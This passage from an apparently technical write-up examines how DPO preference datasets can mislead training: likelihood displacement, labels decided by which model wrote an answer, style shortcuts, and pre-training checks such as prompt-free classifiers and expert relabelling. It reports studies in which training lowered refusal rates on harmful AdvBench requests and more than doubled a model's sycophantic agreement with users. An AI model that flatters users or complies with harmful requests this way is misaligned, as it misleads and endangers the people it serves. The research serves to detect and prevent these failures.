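The direction of the shift is $(1, 0.2) - (1.2, 1) = (-0.2, -0.8)$. Multiplying it by each word's vector, number by number, and adding the results gives the changes in score. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but both fall and "Yes" rises, because the shift points slightly away from negation. (Training also adjusts the word vectors themselves, which this example leaves out.)

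For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of the chosen response to get a vector $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H^-$. They then measure how similar the two responses are to the model:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The first term is the dot product of the two vectors, and the second is the dot product of $H^+$ with itself. In subsets of UltraFeedback, higher CHES scores went with larger drops in the chosen responses' probability, while training on low-scoring subsets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drops, so an expert's small correction isn't risky merely because the two texts share most of their words.

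In the most worrying result, training on labels that favoured refusals made models refuse less. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They preferred refusals to other answers, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were refusals or neither was. The model already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs compared two refusals. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

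The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead. The adjustment matters because pairs with high unadjusted scores often had longer rejected responses, so removing them would leave a dataset in which the chosen responses tended to be longer, creating a length shortcut.

Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of the same type, so they are less likely to cause displacement. But a stock opening also predicts the label most easily in these mixed pairs. Displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, and these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, but a developer who watches only the loss will miss displacement when it happens. Tracking the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training would reveal the drop, and sampling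 new answers to the same prompts would show what the model now produces instead.

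## Experiments that change where the rejected answer comes from

If source confounds do harm, changing who wrote the answers should change the trained model even when the prompts stay the same. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested this on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety prompts and used DPO to train each model on each set.

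### One set of prompts, seven datasets

The test used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column averages the published attack success rates for the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | Successful attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
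|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | Trained model's answer | Source | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Trained model's answer | Source | 56% | 54% |
| Larger open model's answer | Trained model's answer | Source | 50% | 55% |
| Best answer from six small models | Worst answer from the same six | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Best answer from 11 models | Worst answer from the same 11 | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
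| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | The answer people liked less | People | 27% | 26% |
| Trained model's best answer | Trained model's worst answer | Reward model | 16% | 14% |

The human-preferred answers appear in two of the datasets, so they allow the cleanest comparison. With the same prompts and chosen responses, replacing the original rejected responses with the trained model's own answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 27% to 64%.

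For all six models, every dataset that labeled answers by their source led to more successful attacks than any dataset in which people or a reward model compared the answers. With 100 test prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, such as Mistral-7B-v0.3 scoring 3% with its own answers and 5% with the pool of 11 models. The team found a similar overall pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

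These rates count how often a model went along with a harmful request, even if its answer gave no dangerous help. In one published example, the request was for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Three of the trained models described what such a script should do without writing any code, and GPT-4o gave all three a 5. The datasets also differed less on a keyword test, which looks for stock refusal phrases. On this test, Llama-2-7B failed 66% of the time after training on its own answers and 64% of the time when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses. The model may have learned to refuse in phrases that the test doesn't include.

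The results table has no row for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether the worst datasets damaged the models' ability to refuse or failed to improve it.

To test general skills, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ran five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. For any one model, the average score varied by at most 0.02 between datasets, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.37 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, compared with 0.47 with the original pairs. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was 0.50 instead of 0.39, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

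### Fast learning and easy labels

The training curves suggest that some labels were too easy to predict. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but it stayed fairly high and fell slowly when the model being trained wrote both the chosen and rejected responses.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of features, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It gave almost all of GPT-4o's answers scores near 1 and almost all of the trained model's answers scores near 0. When the trained model had written both answers, the scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped much more.

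The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned superficial differences instead of safety. But a linear classifier could also separate a perfect safety dataset if every chosen response was a refusal and every rejected one was harmful. The stronger evidence is that training loss was almost perfect, yet the rate of successful attacks was still high. The model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's answers from its own, but this didn't make it reliably refuse the AdvBench requests.

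They then compared the classifier's loss with the attack rate across models and datasets, and reported that models were safest at moderate separability. They argued that very easy labels reward shortcuts, while very hard ones contain too little information about safety. Models trained on their own answers always had the lowest attack rate, so moderate separability is best only if some other dataset is harder to separate and produces less safe models. The original human-labelled pairs are the most likely candidate, because similar models wrote both answers. But those pairs also have different labellers and authors, so the higher attack rate of models trained on them may have nothing to do with separability.

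### Three controls that did not help

Wang and colleagues looked for the shortcut by removing one possible cue at a time from the pairs with human-preferred answers. The starting rate of 51% matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 60% |
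| Same relevance score for both responses in each pair | 53% |

Removing any one of these cues did not bring the rate much closer to the 10% that the same model reached with its own answers, which suggests that no single cue caused most of the problem. The difference between two such rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so length may have had a modest effect, and the rise after cleaning up the format may be chance.

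The controls don't rule out every shortcut. The team matched average length across the dataset, so length could still predict the label for particular kinds of prompt. They also removed each cue separately, so the model could still use the others, as well as vocabulary and tone. Running the linear classifier again on each controlled dataset would have shown how easily the chosen and rejected answers could still be told apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that more complex hidden factors are involved. That may be true, but an unidentified cue can explain any failed control, so the shortcut explanation needs a different test.

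### Were some of the labels wrong?

A simpler explanation is that labeling answers by their source sometimes marked the worse one as preferred. The models had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they probably refused some of the prompts. The human-preferred answer was only the better of two and could still be harmful. If a harmful preferred answer was paired with the trained model's refusal, training on that pair taught the model to comply.

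This explanation works less well for GPT-4o, which presumably refused most of the harmful prompts, yet its pairs led to almost as many successful attacks. Where GPT-4o and the trained model both refused, DPO may still have made refusals less likely through likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed when most pairs compared two refusals.

Wang and colleagues describe a version of the experiment in which a reward model picks the winner between GPT-4o's answer and the trained model's, but their results table doesn't include it. If the attack rate had stayed high with the labels corrected this way, the case for a shortcut would be much stronger.

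Huang and Goyal made a similar comparison for general chat in *DCRM*. They used the Gemma and Mistral answers behind the emoji shortcut described earlier, one from each model for each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One dataset always marked Gemma's answer as chosen. In another, a reward model chose between the same answers and picked Gemma's about 70% of the time. The average reward margin in favour of the chosen answer was half as large in the first dataset as in the second.

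A third kind of dataset paired the best and worst of five answers from a single model. The table shows win rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after DPO.

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.57 | 10.43 | 8.90 |
| Gemma always chosen over Mistral | 13.26 | 8.99 | 6.68 |
| Gemma against Mistral, reward model decides | 14.13 | 11.51 | 10.55 |
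| Trained model's best and worst answers | 22.36 | 16.81 | 16.67 |

Correcting the labels to agree with the reward model improved all three scores without changing any text. A reward model isn't always right, and the judge used in these benchmarks may favor the same qualities, but the result shows that source-only labels can harm performance even in ordinary conversation. Llama-2's length-corrected score rose slightly with these labels, so Huang and Goyal overstate the harm when they say the labels made models worse than no DPO at all. For Llama-3.2-1B, the low AlpacaEval scores in their main table are listed in their appendix under a different pair of models. The appendix gives 17.79 for the Gemma–Mistral pairs, up from 14.15 before training.

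Training on the model's own answers worked far better than training on either version of the mixed pairs, but part of this advantage came from having more answers to choose from. Mixing two sources did little harm here once a reward model had enough candidates. When the researchers sampled five answers each from Gemma and Mistral and chose the cross-model pair with the widest reward margin, Llama-2 scored 16.20 on length-corrected AlpacaEval, slightly higher than after training on pairs from Gemma alone (15.89) or Mistral alone (15.49).

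Wrong labels can't explain everything, though. In another experiment, Huang and Goyal used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with human solutions as the chosen responses and Llama-2's own as the rejected ones. The human solutions should nearly always be correct, so few pairs could have a wrong answer chosen over a right one. Accuracy still fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The trained model repeated nonsensical calculations and wrote more digits, which were also more common in the human solutions.

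To measure how much of the difference between two answers is useful, the researchers proposed the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward margin, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training. A pair has a high DCRM if the two answers are similar but the reward model rates one clearly higher. Across datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on length-corrected AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, DCRM's correlation was only 0.20.

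Similarity between the chosen and rejected answers is useful only if the chosen answer is still a real improvement. When Huang and Goyal left out the reward margin and picked the most similar answers, Llama-2's AlpacaEval score dropped from 22.41 to 14.81.

### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

Other researchers have deliberately used an answer's source to label it as preferred or rejected, and got good results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference (the "delta") between two answers even when it can already write a better answer than either.

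One experiment removed answers from UltraFeedback that came from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker rejected ones, raised it to 64.5.

Their next experiment shows that a small difference between paired answers can have a large effect on a model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. But after DPO on pairs that preferred an answer with three headings to one with two, it rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the pairs preferred two headings to three, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three, it stayed close to the original. Geng and colleagues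 chose headings as a stand-in for quality, but a model could learn to overuse headings by accident if the stronger author in a dataset uses slightly more of them than the weaker one.

In a test of general skill, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average on the eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the labels reversed lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2. The changes were small, but the direction of the labels clearly mattered.

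The method also worked at a larger scale. Tülu 3 built its preference data from strong models' answers and about $10,000 of GPT-4o scoring. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but always chose an answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model over one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes applying the idea to some good answers that no longer helped as SFT examples. The team paired them with much worse answers to make them useful again. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data contain 125,000 pairs in which the chosen answer always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT judge labeled another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 cover longer conversations.

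DPO on that mixture more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, an increase that a mathematics or coding benchmark would not reveal. Training on the Qwen pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the judged pairs alone. Perhaps the larger Qwen model agrees with users more often than the smaller one, so always choosing its answers also rewarded agreement.

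The more recent *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how widely the method works. The researchers took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs in which the chosen answer always came from Qwen3-4B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. All six models they trained improved on average with the original data. With the Qwen pairs, three got worse, and the other three stayed about the same or improved much less.

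They also trained OLMo 2 1B itself with several different model pairs. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points with the original data and fell by 0.14 with the single-pair data. The biggest gap was in instruction following, where its score rose by 7.79 points with the original data and fell by 0.31 with the single-pair data.

Curci and colleagues give a simple formula for how well one style feature predicts the label. If the larger model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then a classifier that sees only this feature has an accuracy of

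$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, lists alone predict 75% of the labels. The two models can also differ in style within each subject even when the differences cancel out across the dataset. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the smaller model uses them in 20% and 80%. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and chat examples, headings predict nothing overall, but a model that recognises the subject can use them to get 80% of the labels right.

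Drawing answer pairs from more models helped most of the trained models somewhat, even though model size still decided which answer was labeled as preferred, because the larger models in different pairs don't share all the same habits. *More is Less* also found that answers pooled from several models were much safer to train on than fixed pairings, even though its poor results with multi-model data seem to conflict with this finding.

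### How much the chosen response matters

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues studied the quality of answers rather than their source. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into quality levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT but not DPO.

In experiments with UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" while always rejecting the worst answer raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected response from "high" to "worst" while always choosing the best answer raised it only from 33.6 to 36.5. Another test kept the chosen responses the same and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected responses, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

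The size of the quality gap therefore mattered much less than the quality of the chosen responses. But these experiments don't show that the source of the rejected response is unimportant, because a reward model assigned every label and several models supplied the answers. The reward model may also have scored responses partly on style.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve, which is hard to square with the gains from weak answers. Their own formula shows how both could happen. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

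$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the chosen distribution, so the chosen responses do set a ceiling. But with the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses have a greeting, compared with 30% of otherwise similar rejected ones. The odds of a greeting are then 3.5 times higher on the chosen side, and the optimal solution multiplies the reference model's odds by $3.5^{10}$, or about 276,000. Real training stops long before this point, but the formula explains how a model can go well beyond its chosen responses, whether in a useful skill or in a formatting habit such as bold headings.

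They also tested pairs in which the model generated the rejected responses during training, while the chosen responses were always the same best answers. Each response's source still determined its label, but the AlpacaEval score rose from 12.7 to 37.6. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8, so the model was mostly learning to imitate good answers.

One difference from *More is Less* may be that the rejected responses kept changing. With a fixed set of pairs, GPT-4o's style still predicts every label after the model has learned it, so the loss can approach zero before the model learns much else. If the model keeps generating new rejected responses, they start to share that style, and the style becomes less useful for predicting the label.

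### Pairs with narrow score margins

Two answers from the same model often have a narrower score margin than one from a strong model and one from a weak model, so it matters whether narrow-margin pairs are worth using. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by score margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Wider margins made the loss fall faster and improved AlpacaEval results. A rapidly falling loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a harmful shortcut.

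Their method, MixDPO, trains with DPO on the pairs with wider margins, then with SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with margins below 0.5. SFT doesn't train the model to avoid the other answer, so a wrong label does less damage if both answers are good.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
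| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |

The Arena-Hard score fell, so the results don't support Pang and colleagues' claim of a consistent improvement. The method is also sensitive to the cut-off. Using SFT for all pairs with margins below 1.5 lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score to 3.80, almost the same as before preference training. They compared margins within UltraFeedback, where different models usually wrote the two answers, so their results don't show how narrow-margin pairs from a single model would perform.

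### Safety, general skill and the choice of test

The difference between safety and general skill explains some of the disagreement. When a stronger model writes the chosen response, that response reflects both its wording and its skill, so a model that imitates both can still get better at mathematics or conversation. But the smaller model may already be able to refuse harmful requests. Pairing two of its own answers, one that refuses and one that doesn't, then shows the choice to refuse more clearly than pairing its answer with one from GPT-4o, which also differs in style.

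But labeling answers only by which model wrote them can damage general skills too, which weakens the claim in *More is Less* that the problem is specific to safety. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, always choosing Gemma over Mistral lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.28% to 18.62% when the prompt included five worked examples. Having a reward model label the same answers lowered it only to 22.16%. The five benchmarks in *More is Less* are mostly multiple choice, so their scores could easily fail to reflect a change in how a model writes or works through a problem.

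Geng and colleagues succeeded with a single pair of models, while Curci and colleagues mostly failed. Both groups wanted better general skills and tested mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following, so neither the target nor the choice of test explains the different results. But they used different prompts, trained different models and took their answers from different pairs of models. Training the same starting model on each group's data would show whether the data or the model being trained was responsible.

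## Checks that can be run on a dataset before training

The most direct way to compare versions of a dataset is to train a model on each, but this is slow and expensive, and an average benchmark score may not reveal the shortcuts a model has learned. Cheaper checks can be run on the preference pairs before training, though some also require access to the judge or a few days of an expert's time.

### Counting surface features

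In the simplest check, a short program tabulates each response's length, its opening phrase, and the number of lists, headings and hedging words such as "perhaps". For each feature, the developer then counts how often the chosen response has it, or has more of it, among the pairs whose responses differ on that feature.

Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses can miss a length shortcut. Suppose the chosen response is 10 words longer in 90 pairs and 90 words shorter in 10 pairs. The averages are identical, but always picking the longer response gets 90% of the labels right. Each subject also needs its own table, because opposite patterns can cancel out when subjects are combined, as in the earlier example of headings in mathematics and chat.

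Simple counts can expose a problem in a dataset within minutes. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines five open DPO datasets. One, Code-Preference-Pairs, has over 55,000 pairs of programs. The chosen program works and has inline explanations, while the rejected one has planted bugs and no comments pointing them out. In some pairs, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one only adds commentary. A model could therefore get many labels right by preferring commented code.

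To find telltale words without guessing them in advance, a developer can compute each word's pointwise mutual information with the label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{chosen}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{chosen})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{chosen})}$$

If a word appears in 8% of chosen responses and 2% of rejected ones, its pointwise mutual information with the chosen label is $\log(0.04/(0.05 \times 0.5))$, or 0.47. The value is 0 for a word that is equally common in both.

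### Agreement with the user

A simple program can count bullet points, but recognising whether a response agrees with the user takes some understanding of the text. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a judge model to find the claims in each user's message, decide whether they were valid, and then place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

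They applied this to three datasets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy of a rule that always picks the more agreeable response and chooses at random when the two are equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Chosen response less agreeable | Accuracy of the rule |
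|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 55% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 54% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 51% |

Agreement is a weak cue in all three datasets. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and when the judge counted only inappropriate agreement, the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

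Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This conclusion fits poorly with Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in their main breakdown, 23.4 points, is for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. The corresponding gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so a developer who combined the three datasets would be training on different preferences about when to disagree.

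They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree too broadly.

### Features that nobody listed

Both checks require the developer to decide what to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identifies candidate features automatically.

The method converts both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four are active in any pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model tests that description on 300 other pairs, and the team discards descriptions that fail. A logistic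 regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

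Political preference probably doesn't explain the figure for sustainability, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these pairs might learn to avoid the subject even when a user wants to hear about it.

The refusal result was more serious. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and most people chose the one that complied. To see whether these labels affected training, the team trained a small reward model on the Arena data and ran it on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9% on safety. After the team reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a newly trained reward model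 scored 46.2% on safety, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test. This showed that the method had found labels that affected training. Training the small reward model was also a useful check, because a score far below chance means that the model learned the opposite of what the test rewards.

The features still miss a good deal of the information that predicts which response wins. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. The team also left out questions with objectively right answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The method could therefore reveal that people prefer bulleted answers, but it probably couldn't reveal that they chose answers with factual errors.

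*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim and prompts a language model to write out the principles behind a set of preferences. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

### A classifier that never sees the prompt

Many weak cues can add up to a strong one. To measure their combined effect, a developer can train a simple classifier to pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt.

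The idea comes from language inference, a task in which a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

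The workers had left clues, which the researchers call annotation artefacts. They often wrote false hypotheses by adding words such as "nobody" or "no", and hypotheses that might be true by adding a reason, which made them longer. Their instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The instructions paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the true hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true hypothesis. Experts who all work from the same example answer could leave similar traces in preference data.

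Machine-written data have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns.

For preference pairs, the developer should shuffle the order of the two responses. All pairs from one prompt should go in either the training set or the test set, because the classifier may otherwise recognise an answer from its training data. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% on average, and with 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy within about three points of that could be luck.

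The parallel with language inference is imperfect because an answer can be visibly good or bad on its own, whereas a hypothesis on its own shouldn't reveal whether it follows from a premise. "Mars has one moon" is wrong whatever the prompt was. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt to their embeddings didn't improve predictions, perhaps because an answer usually makes the question clear. It is therefore normal for a classifier that sees only the answers to score above 50%, even on good data. It helps to train a second classifier on only surface counts, such as length and number of lists, because it has no access to the content.

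A low score also doesn't show that a dataset is free of artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a language-inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 21–29% from hypotheses alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and presents this as evidence that the data are robust against simple artefacts. But the test used two general-purpose Gemma models, which could learn the dataset's clues only by training on its labels. A model that answers "possibly true" whenever the premise is missing would also score below 33.3%, with or without artefacts.

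### The same accuracy from two different datasets

In the invented dataset from earlier, the chosen response has a greeting in 95% of pairs and is correct in 80%. Exactly one response in each pair has the greeting, and exactly one is correct. The table of counts would show greetings in 95% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones, and a classifier given only surface features would reach 95% accuracy.

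Giving the classifier each answer's correctness in addition to the greeting wouldn't raise its accuracy. The average loss is 0.500 with correctness alone, 0.199 with the greeting alone and 0.160 with both, so correctness adds a little information that the accuracy figure doesn't reflect.

Suppose that in another dataset, careful annotators always choose the correct answer, and its author happens to add a greeting 95% of the time. The counts and the surface classifier's accuracy would be the same.

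| | Judge rewards greetings | Annotators reward correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting predicts the winner | 95% | 95% |
| Correctness predicts the winner | 80% | 100% |
| Correct answer wins when it has the greeting | 99% | 100% |
| Correct answer wins when its rival has the greeting | 17% | 100% |

High accuracy is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the labels are bad. Good answers often look different from bad ones, for example because a full explanation needs more words. The same caution applies to the classifier in *More is Less* that separated GPT-4o's answers from a smaller model's almost perfectly.

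Only the last row distinguishes the two datasets, and filling it in requires knowing which answers are correct. If an expert checked 300 random pairs, about 69 from the first dataset and 15 from the second would have the greeting on the wrong answer, which is enough to tell 17% from 100%.

Deleting every pair that the surface classifier gets right can reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. In the first dataset, this would leave only the 5% of pairs in which the response with a greeting loses, so a model could predict every label by choosing the response without one. Gururangan and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that removing all the false hypotheses that contain "no" would make the word a sign that a hypothesis isn't false.

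"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" used the split between easy and hard examples for testing. The best of three language-inference models scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that a simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the ones it got wrong. A developer can report a reward model's accuracy separately for easy and hard pairs. A reward model that relied entirely on greetings would score 95% on the whole invented dataset and 0% on the hard pairs.

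### Predicting the author

If the dataset records which model or person wrote each response, the developer should first count how often each author's responses win, then train a classifier to recognise the author from the text, again keeping all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. If the authors answered different prompts, the classifier may recognise their topics instead of their prose.

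Authorship is a usable shortcut only if it predicts the label and is recognisable from the text. In Huang and Goyal's mixed dataset, Gemma's answer beat Mistral's about 70% of the time when a reward model chose. Suppose that a classifier could identify the Gemma answer in 90% of pairs, and that its mistakes had nothing to do with which answer won. Always picking the answer it attributed to Gemma would be right in

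$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of pairs. In the version where Gemma always won, it would be right in 90%.

A win rate doesn't reveal how much better one author is. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model a user who compares answers from two language models, A and B, as follows:

$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which an attentive user prefers A, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. A 60% win rate could equally come from an attentive user and a slightly better model ($\eta = 1$, $\mu = 0.6$) or from a careless user and a model that is always better ($\eta = 0.2$, $\mu = 1$).

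Cai and Li propose using such win rates to find careless users and drop their labels. This should make the labels more accurate, but it also makes authorship a better predictor of which response is preferred. If attentive users prefer A 70% of the time and half of all users click at random, A wins 60% of the comparisons before filtering and 70% afterwards. The filter could also remove an attentive user whose prompts happen to suit B.

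An authorship check won't find differences between two answers by the same model, such as one written with hints and one without. If the classifier can't tell the authors apart, that is mildly reassuring, but a larger model might still learn to tell them apart during training.

### Restyling a sample

The checks so far find features that go with winning. To find out whether a judge responds to a feature, the developer can change it and ask again:

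1. Draw a few hundred pairs and have the judge compare each pair afresh, in both orders.
2. Rewrite the rejected response in the style of the chosen one, for example by adding the same kind of greeting and layout, and leave the facts alone.
3. Have a person confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.
4. Ask the judge again, in both orders, and count how often the rewritten response now wins.
5. Repeat with a plain paraphrase that keeps the original style.

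The paraphrase controls for side effects of rewriting, as the second rewrite does in RATE. If, hypothetically, 8% of verdicts flip after a paraphrase and 30% flip after restyling, roughly 22 of those 30 percentage points are due to the style. A developer who also collects human verdicts on the two versions can calculate the judge's skew and miscalibration for that feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

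Restyling detects only the features someone thought to change, and it works best on features a rewriter can add without touching the content. It also tests only the judge, and a judge's preference for emojis does no harm if none of the dataset's answers contain any. Movva and colleagues found that which features vary in a dataset depends largely on how its answers were produced. Pairs in PRISM, which samples from 21 models, differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompts one model for four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in topic.

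### Blind relabelling by experts

Experts can check the labels directly. The developer draws pairs from narrow, middle and wide score margins, removes the labels, scores and authors' names, and shuffles the order. At least two experts then judge each pair and can call a tie. It helps to ask them which answer is correct before asking which they prefer, because judgments of correctness provide information about substance that the surface checks lack.

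Narrow-margin pairs matter because they probably contain most of the errors. Suppose 40% of the pairs in a dataset have narrow margins and 65% of their labels are right, while 95% of the remaining labels are right. Accuracy over the whole dataset is 83%, but a sample of only wide-margin pairs would give an estimate of 95%.

An independent reward model can give an inexpensive early indication of what experts might find. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in their five datasets with a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from ties and near-ties. GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, so the choice of winner was arbitrary, and most margins in HelpSteer were close to zero.

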